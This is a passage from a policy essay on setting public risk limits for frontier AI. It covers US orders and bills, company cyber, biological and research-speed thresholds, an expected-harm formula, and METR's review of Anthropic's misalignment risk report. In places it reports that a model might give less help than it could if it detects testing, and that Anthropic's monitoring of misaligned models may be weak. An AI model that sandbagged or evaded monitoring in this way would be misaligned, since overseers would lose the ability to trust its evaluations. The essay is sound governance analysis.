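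Britain's limits for nuclear power have a more openly political origin. Frank Layfield, who led a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1987 that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator published a version for comment in 1988 and revised it in 1992. Koessler and colleagues report that, under the current limits, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

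That middle band would suit AI quite well, because no single number separates safe models from dangerous ones. A government could forbid the worst risks outright and ask companies to justify the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum lists several weaknesses in this comparison. A nuclear plant has one purpose, whereas a frontier model has thousands, and the knowledge of biology that helps to discover drugs may also help to make weapons. Engineers know from experience how often a valve fails, while estimates of AI risk rest mostly on expert opinion. Aviation rules deal mainly with accidents, but AI may also be misused by terrorists, who can try another method if one fails. These differences make it harder to tell whether a model meets a limit, and a limit that nobody can check would achieve little. They have little bearing, however, on who should choose the limit.

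### From a public limit to a capability threshold

To avoid some of this difficulty, Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, and then using the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to determine which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government decides no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 20 people a year would seriously attempt such an attack. The model may then add at most 5 in a million to each person's chance of success, because 20 times 5 in a million is 1 in 10,000. Biosafety specialists would work out what level of help in the laboratory could produce an increase of that size. That level becomes the capability threshold, which a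 developer can test for.

The calculation also depends heavily on the estimates. If the analysts expected 200 attempts rather than 20, the permitted increase would shrink to 0.5 in a million, and a much weaker model might cross the threshold. A company that supplied its own estimates could therefore regain much of the power the government had taken away. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. When a government sets the limit, a public body or another party with no stake in the release needs to check the assumptions behind each capability threshold.

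Even then, the three researchers want thresholds to inform decisions alongside other considerations, because they think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable for a strict rule. They do see an advantage in stating the limit in terms of harm. Such a limit doesn't commit anyone to a particular safety measure too early, and it can stay the same as tests and safeguards change.

### What the US government already does

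The US government already reviews some models before release. In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the order's review procedure. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. If a model reaches a classified threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

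The order directs federal agencies but does not oblige developers to submit anything. Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, described participation as voluntary that same week in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Stan reports that an earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period. In July, officials and developers discussed voluntary standards covering benchmarks and timelines for new models, and who should get access to them in the United States and abroad. In September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities kept to what Duball calls a "self-regulatory framework".

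In practice the White House seems to have more influence than the order gives it. A company that needs the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Representative Ted Lieu mentioned recent White House "clampdowns" on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

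This arrangement gives the government a role in release decisions but gives the public little say. Only a small group knows where the threshold lies, so voters can't tell how much risk officials are accepting on their behalf. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities and leaves out biological weapons. The NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, much as critics object to companies judging their own models.

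It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models before officials make the final decision. It also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would improve the checking but leave the threshold secret. Some secrecy makes sense because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But a government could keep the test secret and still publish the level of harm the test is meant to prevent.

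### Three bills in Congress

Legislation could turn these informal powers into public ones. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives, a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators worked on a separate draft that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that these talks had stalled by 29 September, the day the companies signed the Joint Commitment.

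The proposals became stronger after the midterm elections. Three bills were under discussion in early December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reports he introduced on 3 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' main provisions.

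| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who sets the standard | The government | Federal licensing system | No binding federal standards |
| How the government can stop a release | The Commerce Secretary can block it | By withholding approval, which every advanced model needs | By blocking a dangerous model |
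| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the view that governments should set the limits. The revised FRONTIER Act is more like the state laws, because it would let the government stop a dangerous model without first setting a maximum level of danger for all models.

Licensing and blocking would also have different effects in an understaffed agency. Under licensing, a model stays unreleased until officials approve it, so a shortage of staff leads to delays. If officials can only block a release, the model goes out unless they act in time, and the shortage leads to unchecked releases. The SAFE draft reduces that danger by requiring tests before companies use models even internally, which should give officials earlier warning.

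SAFE also has the most direct limits on development. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such powers go well beyond a release threshold, and supporters would have to justify them on different grounds, since a model can meet every limit at release and still be part of a development process that nobody controls.

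People who otherwise agree about regulation disagree about who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint from OpenAI, suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a private industry built from nothing. Government testing would depend on CAISI's capacity. ARI also wants the government to provide the first independent checks, because no private market for them exists yet. It would let approved private assessors take over gradually, as long as the government kept the authority to act when they fail.

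SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit that description well. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the way to make companies face consequences for breaking their other obligations. It notes that OpenAI's blueprint offers liability only as a principle, which still has to be turned into a workable standard.

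A statute can protect companies as well as restrain them. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that received an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government had to justify the order, and then go to court. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), this procedure would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would also have received a copy of each order. A company that defied an order would have faced penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $300 million for a single violation lasting 30 days. The July version would also have stopped states from adding new substantive duties on catastrophic risk, but the revised bill does not block stronger state laws.

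All three bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will then have to introduce them again. Even with Democrats in control of both houses, Trump could veto them.

### Australia and the United Nations

Australia decided to legislate after the Medicare incident. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November that developers of the most advanced models would have six legal obligations:

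- keep models secure during development and after release
- look for serious risks and bring them under control
- let independent evaluators test their models
- tell the government quickly about any major incident
- make their safety and security frameworks public
- revise their practices when standards change.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties and impose penalties. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. When it announced the plan, it had not published a bill or the size of the penalties. Mills notes that the government also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

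The obligations would be binding, but they do not yet amount to a government limit, because companies would still publish their own frameworks, as in California, and Australia has not decided on any thresholds. If the new regulator only checks whether companies follow their frameworks, Australia will have a stricter form of public verification. Australia could become one of the first countries to set limits if the regulator writes the standards that companies must meet.

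No single country can represent everyone whom a frontier model endangers. An American limit on pandemic risk would also determine how much risk Australians or Kenyans bear, although they cannot vote in American elections. National regulation therefore gives only some of the people exposed to a risk a say in it. The argument that all of them should have a say supports global governance of AI, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for, though his call has no legal force.

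### Whether the law can keep up

The SAFE draft shows why critics consider legislation too slow. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed the bill. If that happened in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome the bill, call this delay its biggest problem.

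Congress can introduce a bill faster than its reputation suggests, but passing one is harder. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July FRONTIER Act, points out that the Act's sponsors needed only seven weeks to turn part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill. Over four months later, Congress had not passed it, and Trahan had rewritten it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

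Deciding on an acceptable level of harm is the slowest part of setting a standard, but it may also be the part that changes least. The aviation limit of one in a billion has stayed the same through several generations of aircraft, while the methods for meeting it have changed a great deal. A legislature could fix the acceptable level of harm in a statute and let a regulator update the tests every few months. This would not help with a dangerous model that appeared before the regulator was ready, so emergency powers matter a good deal. Officials using them would have to judge each model without an agreed standard, roughly as they do now.

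### Regulatory capture

A regulator can also come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later. The danger is greater than usual with AI because so few people understand frontier models.

Aviation also shows the danger of setting a strict limit but letting the company decide what it applies to. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the software in normal flight as less than catastrophic, so it did not have to meet the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit.

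Supporters of government limits can answer that self-regulation has the same weakness to a greater degree, because the company controls the limit as well as the analysis. Governments can also design institutions to resist capture. America's nuclear regulator, for example, bases inspectors at power plants but limits how many years each can stay at one site so that they don't get too close to the staff. SAFE's evaluators inside AI companies would need a similar rule. Public criteria and court review would also help, as would regulators in other countries. For example, China, the European Union and others grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

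None of these measures deals with the government's own interests. An intelligence agency may value a model that finds software flaws, and a president may want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Either might accept a risk that the public would refuse, so a limit that the executive branch sets alone and in secret is a poor substitute for one that Congress has debated.

### Development abroad

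Strict national rules may lead developers to work elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that fixed safety standards could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It says developers may be unable to maintain such standards unless they are shared across the industry or between countries. This is a problem for a national limit, but it also explains why a company might prefer a limit that binds it and all its domestic rivals to a promise that only it keeps.

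A government can also base its rules on where companies offer a model rather than where they develop it. The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe, wherever they were trained, so a company that moves its laboratory to another continent must still comply unless it also gives up its European customers. Few developers would want to give up a market as large as the United States. Moving would also mean persuading specialist staff to relocate and finding enough computing power elsewhere.

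Market rules have much less effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. Once the weights are online, people in any country can download them, including people who would never have been legitimate customers. A strict American limit could then hold back American companies while a comparable Chinese model circulated freely, and the risk to Americans might barely fall.

Aviation dealt with a similar problem through a treaty. Countries agree on minimum safety standards through a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and can refuse entry to airlines that fall short. Open model weights don't have to arrive at a place where a country could turn them away, as aircraft do. A limit on open models would therefore have to bind the developer before publication, so the government of the developer's own country would have to agree to it.

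## Whether thresholds can be measured and compared across companies

An international agreement on open models would need a threshold that officials in different countries could apply to the same model with the same result. Company standards and public verification need one too. An industry body can't certify auditors to look for "significant" uplift until they agree how much uplift is significant, and a court can't easily punish a company for breaking a promise if nobody can measure compliance. Cyberattacks are a good place to look for such a threshold, because real attacks leave records and testers can run a simulated attack from start to finish.

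### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Google DeepMind's framework has one cyber threshold, and Google kept its wording in the April 2026 version. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds.

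| Company | Level | What a model must do to reach it | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | | |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expected harm |
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Capability |
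| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a single broad instruction | Capability |

Since Anthropic dropped the cyber category in February 2026, its voluntary policy has given outsiders no level of cyber ability to test for. The company does take the risk seriously. The framework it published to comply with SB 53 has capability tiers that cover cyber offence, and its filters for the Fable 5 model sort cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk as one of four catastrophic risks that legislation should address.

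In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow OpenAI's High and Critical levels, though Tier 2 adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". The document defines severe harm much as SB 53 does, but its tier descriptions do not explain how either level of ability would lead to that much harm.

An outsider applying OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity would have to decide which targets are "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, calls the threshold "pretty vague" and notes that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. Test scores only partly settle whether a model has reached the threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and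 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High. Its framework for regulators describes the final decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so someone with the same scores could reasonably reach a different verdict.

OpenAI's top cyber level, Critical, has no counterpart at the other two companies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, so it would have no higher level for an equally capable model.

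Companies also differ in what they require once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Google DeepMind requires acceptable security for the weights of a model that reaches its cyber level, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release.

### Two kinds of trigger

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to make companies' thresholds comparable. They classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and point out that one model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

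A model that can break into a reasonably well-protected company network by itself would meet the High threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much more damage criminals would do with the model. The added damage could be small if criminals already had equally good tools, or if defenders quickly fixed the flaws the model exploits.

A harm-based trigger can also be the stricter of the two. A model that writes convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords, might never break into a network. Criminals could still use it millions of times and do more total damage than a few sophisticated attacks. Google DeepMind's wording covers only "high impact" attacks, so it might not cover this case, but a threshold on total expected harm would.

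The harm a model adds also depends on when it is used. IT Brief New Zealand describes an example from Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions). A model that found Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, before its public disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it today gives them nothing new because ordinary scanners already detect it.

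Companies also measure against different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For biological weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, but the paper finds no stated baseline in its cyber thresholds. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. To apply all of these thresholds, an outside tester would need a different comparison group for each company.

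Two releases in April 2026 had very different consequences under the companies' policies. AISI tests models on TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy required no cyber-specific measures for Mythos Preview, which did better on the test, although the company could take precautions voluntarily.

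### The expected-harm formula

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, a minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, and each company could still set a stricter one. For cyberattacks they convert a model's abilities into dollars of expected harm a year. They divide attacks into ten types, or pathways, and calculate for each:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success.

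To find the model's contribution, the researchers subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then add up the differences:

added harm = sum over all pathways of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

A model can add harm by increasing the number of attempts, making each one more likely to succeed, or making a success more damaging. The paper's calculations include the first two effects and hold the damage from each success constant.

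The last step adjusts for how widely the company releases the model:

added harm under a release condition = s × added harm under public access

The multiplier s is 1 for public access, in which customers use the model through the company's servers. It is 2 for open weights, because users can remove the model's restrictions and build it into an automated attack. It is far below 1 when only approved users have access. The same model may therefore be acceptable if only a hundred vetted security firms can use it, but not if everyone can use it, a distinction that the wording of a capability threshold usually leaves out.

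The cyber inputs are mostly Anterola and colleagues' own illustrative estimates. They started from outside research that puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated each of the ten pathways' share of this total, how many attempts AI would add, and how much each release condition would reduce access.

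### A worked example with ransomware

One pathway is ransomware against large organisations, in which criminals take over a company's computers and demand payment. The calculation starts with a year without AI:

50,000 attempts × 0.50 chance of success × $4 million = $100 billion

The researchers then assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 10%, or 5,000 a year. They take the chance of success for these extra attempts from the model's 6 completions in 10 on TLO:

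5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Total harm in this pathway rises from $100 billion without AI to $112 billion with it, an increase of $12 billion. If the company published the model's weights, the multiplier of 2 would raise this increase to $24 billion. With filters on dangerous requests, the paper's multiplier for this pathway is 0.55, which gives $6.6 billion. If only approved users had access, the multiplier would be 0.009, which gives about $108 million.

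The chance of success is the least certain number in the example. In an earlier test, only 3 in 10 attempts were completed, which would halve the added harm from $12 billion to $6 billion. The paper's second estimate, which multiplies the chances of completing each stage of an attack, is only 8.4% and would reduce the added harm to about $1.7 billion. But that estimate is inconsistent with the paper's other assumptions, because it would make attackers with AI much less successful than the paper assumes they are without it. The researchers acknowledge the sevenfold gap between their two estimates and leave it as an open question.

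The example could also underestimate the harm the model adds, because it assumes that only the 5,000 extra attempts benefit from the model. If the original 50,000 attempts also became 60% likely to succeed, total harm would reach $132 billion, of which the model would have added $32 billion. And the number of attempts could rise by much more than 10%, since one criminal with an autonomous model could attack many companies at once.

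### Changing the baseline and the release

The paper repeats the calculation for all ten pathways and tests it across the range of estimates for global cybercrime. The table shows the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
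| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Approved users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Inside the company only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Every estimate of added harm is ten times higher at one end of the baseline's range than at the other. The release condition matters even more, since public access causes over 200 times as much added harm as access for approved users.

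Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year, taken from the damage figure in SB 53. Public access exceeds this level in every column, even with filters. In the middle column, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of that from ordinary public access to get below it. Access for approved users stays below the reference level, but by a factor of only three in the middle column. The multipliers behind that result have no published source, so the researchers treat them as targets for an auditor to check rather than as evidence that such a programme is safe.

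The law's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the paper's $67.9 billion is a year's total harm from many incidents. About 73% of that total comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and common malware. Each successful attack in the paper's phishing pathway costs $10,000, so a large total does not mean that the model could cause a single catastrophe.

Because of this mismatch, the dollar test distinguishes poorly between models. Under the paper's other assumptions, a model that never completed TLO would still add about $49.9 billion, compared with $67.9 billion for one as capable as Mythos Preview. Both figures are far above the $1 billion limit, so the test would count against public access to a model that fails every full TLO attack almost as strongly as to one that completes most of them. A regulator using this method would need a higher limit or a separate calculation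 for the largest attacks.

The totals also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total for public access would fall to about $30.7 billion. Even if it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain from more skilled attackers. Both figures assume that defences against those attackers don't improve.

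### A cyber threshold that outsiders could check

The paper's proposed cyber threshold has several levels, none of which depends on the dollar estimates. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the whole TLO attack at least some of the time. Higher levels would cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-protected targets without help. The researchers chose TLO because no model before 2026 had completed it, so the first completions marked a clear change in what models could do.

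Testers would have to give every model the same software tools and the same budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Otherwise, a company could make a model look safer by stopping the test early, because models do better with larger budgets. AISI's researchers found improvements of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

The number of attempts matters as much as the budget. A model with a 2% chance of completing the attack would succeed at least once in about 18% of ten-attempt tests, but in about 87% of hundred-attempt tests. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers to fix the number in advance. They would also count a model as crossing the threshold only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the result. But with the kind of interval they propose, a single success puts the lower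 end above zero, however many attempts fail. Requiring two or three completions would do more to prevent a chance result.

An outside tester with access to the model could check this threshold today without first agreeing with the company on what "reasonably hardened" means. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed it. However, success on one simulated network does not show how a model would perform against real defenders, and a developer could train a model to do well on a familiar test. The paper also acknowledges that nobody could yet enforce the threshold across companies.

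### Why there is no figure for biological risk

The three companies word their first biological threshold similarly. Each is concerned about attackers with limited training or resources, and the Frontier Model Forum recorded much the same agreement in its 2025 biosafety brief. The paper found no way to turn this shared wording into a number.

Anthropic has had trouble applying its own thresholds. In April 2026 it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold, and that "many models already" qualified for the higher one if it was read literally. The next month it rewrote the higher threshold to describe a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, on a well-resourced weapons team. The new wording describes the danger more precisely, but researchers can't easily test it by giving such a team the model and seeing whether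 the team succeeds. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The expected-harm formula can in principle cover biological attacks, with harm measured in casualties instead of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. For example, a hypothetical group with a 1 in 2 chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing everything after it has an overall chance of 1 in 20,000. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would double this to 1 in 10,000, but any further increase would require help with the practical stages.

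Those practical stages are the hardest to assess. An attacker may have several ways to complete one of them, and a calculation that includes only one would underestimate the risk. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Better biological design tools and automated laboratories may also make these stages easier over time.

Researchers can check their assumptions about cyberattacks against records of real attacks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history. Researchers therefore lack data on how often such attacks are attempted, how often they succeed and how much harm they typically do. Experts can estimate all three, but there are too few real attacks to check the estimates against.

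The available tests do not show whether a novice could complete an attack, even though AI models now score close to the maximum on some sets of questions about planning one. On a test of practical virology knowledge, a leading model scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. Anthropic's uplift trials come closer, because they measure how much a model improves people's detailed laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. A model might also have given less help than it could if it detected that it was being tested.

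Anterola and colleagues conclude that no biological test meets all three of their requirements: it must leave room for stronger models to score higher, be accepted beyond one company, and cover an entire attack. They describe a possible threshold for when the evidence exists, but don't recommend using it yet. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of their estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the attacker's overall chance of success, provided the improvement came mainly from the practical stages.

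Even a shared threshold that worked would not match SB 53 exactly, because the companies' biological thresholds mainly concern mass casualties, while the law also covers much smaller attacks. A developer could stay below a shared threshold for pandemics and still create a risk that the law covers.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure how quickly AI is improving instead of using the formula, because nobody can yet reliably link faster research to a particular number of deaths.

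OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already set thresholds by comparing the pace of AI progress with an earlier pace. OpenAI's threshold is met when a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's refers to "double the rate of progress", meaning two years' worth in one year, if automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. Google DeepMind's describes progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no figure.

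The researchers' common threshold is a model that makes AI improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers to fit both OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. A year at double speed produces 24 months of progress, and three months at five times normal speed produce 15 months. Both are 12 months more than normal for the period.

The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It divides the increase in score between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compares that rate with the company's earlier trend. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the rate was about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, measured between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4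 points a year. Anthropic's models were therefore improving about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of the proposed threshold.

This rule misses acceleration that is slower but lasts longer. If progress ran at three times the earlier rate for a year, it would produce two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires. But it would never cross the common threshold, because the rate would stay below five times the earlier rate. Adding a second condition, such as progress at twice the earlier rate for a year, would cover such cases.

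Companies could also stay below the threshold by delaying a release, since a longer interval makes progress look slower. The researchers suggest that auditors may need to see models before release. Different benchmarks can produce different scores. The Mythos figures come from Anthropic's own version of the index, so they are not directly comparable with other companies' public scores.

The score can't show why progress sped up. A company might have bought more computing power. AI can also make research much faster while other obstacles hold overall progress steady. Anthropic decided in its July 2026 policy that this case would not cross the threshold, because progress might not accelerate further. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the policy, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would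 also cross the threshold.

Judging an individual model is no easier. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A rate of progress is easier for outsiders to calculate, but it measures only acceleration that has already happened, while Anthropic's threshold also covers acceleration the company expects.

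### The problem of false precision

Critics could object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. The paper gives its central cyber estimate to the nearest ten million dollars, as $67.90 billion, but uncertainty about the size of cybercrime alone puts it anywhere between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The researchers have not yet combined the uncertainties in all of their inputs, so the true range should be wider. A politician or company could easily quote the single figure without the range.

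Every release already depends on a guess about risk, whether or not the company publishes a number. If a company only announces that the remaining risk is acceptable, an expert on ransomware has nothing specific to correct. If it publishes its assumption of 5,000 extra attempts a year, the expert can show that criminals have the staff and equipment for only half as many, or for many more. Everyone could then see how the correction changes the estimate. In the worked example, halving the number of attempts would reduce the added harm to $6 billion.

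The reply is convincing only if each number has its own evidence. The researchers chose the values for their ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, so someone who lowers the estimate for ransomware must raise the estimate for another pathway or change the total. Anterola and colleagues accept this criticism and want to replace the values with independent data, so that each estimate "can be rejected on its own terms".

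Some conclusions can hold despite large errors in the estimates. With the central baseline, added harm from public access would fall below $1 billion a year only if the researchers had overestimated it by a factor of about 68. The conclusion about approved users is much more sensitive, since an error of a little more than a factor of three would reverse it. Publishing the calculation lets readers see how much error each conclusion can withstand, but it doesn't establish whether $1 billion a year is the right limit.

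### Who would have to supply the missing numbers

Academics are well placed to estimate the baseline cost of cybercrime and to combine surveys of victims with data on the cost of attacks. Biosecurity researchers could run studies in which experts estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and explain where they disagree. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is already working on biological risk for the EU AI Act. Specialists in measuring AI progress could test whether the common research threshold gives the same result when the benchmarks change.

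Companies have most of the information about safeguards. They know how often users get round filters, how many banned customers return with new accounts, and how many criminals pass an identity check. They could also supply the dates when models became available internally and the computing power used for each improvement. Whether a release is acceptable can depend on these numbers, so the paper calls for independent auditors to check them.

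Government testing institutes such as AISI can run the same simulated attack on several companies' models. Police and cybersecurity agencies could provide incident reports, and intelligence agencies could estimate how much AI helps hostile states. Biodefence officials can judge practical barriers that academics may not know about. Where the details are secret, governments may have to publish ranges or let cleared reviewers examine the details. Insurers and incident-response companies also have useful records, especially about the cost of ransomware.

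## Whether outside reviewers have the access, staff and independence they need

An auditor checking a company's assumptions has to see the evidence behind them, understand it, and be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, each time under different terms, so its work best shows how these conditions affect a review.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

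Some reviews rely mostly on evidence from the company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

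In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. If Anthropic did miss such misalignment, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm.

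Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

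That last doubt makes the verdict much less reassuring. A reader might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the reviewers would correctly call a low risk low 90% of the time, but would also call a high risk low 60% of the time, their verdict that the risk is low should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If they would call a high risk low just 10% of the time, the same verdict should reduce it to about 1%. METR's agreement will also become less reassuring as models improve, because it depends on the models' abilities being limited.

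Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

### METR's assessment of research speed

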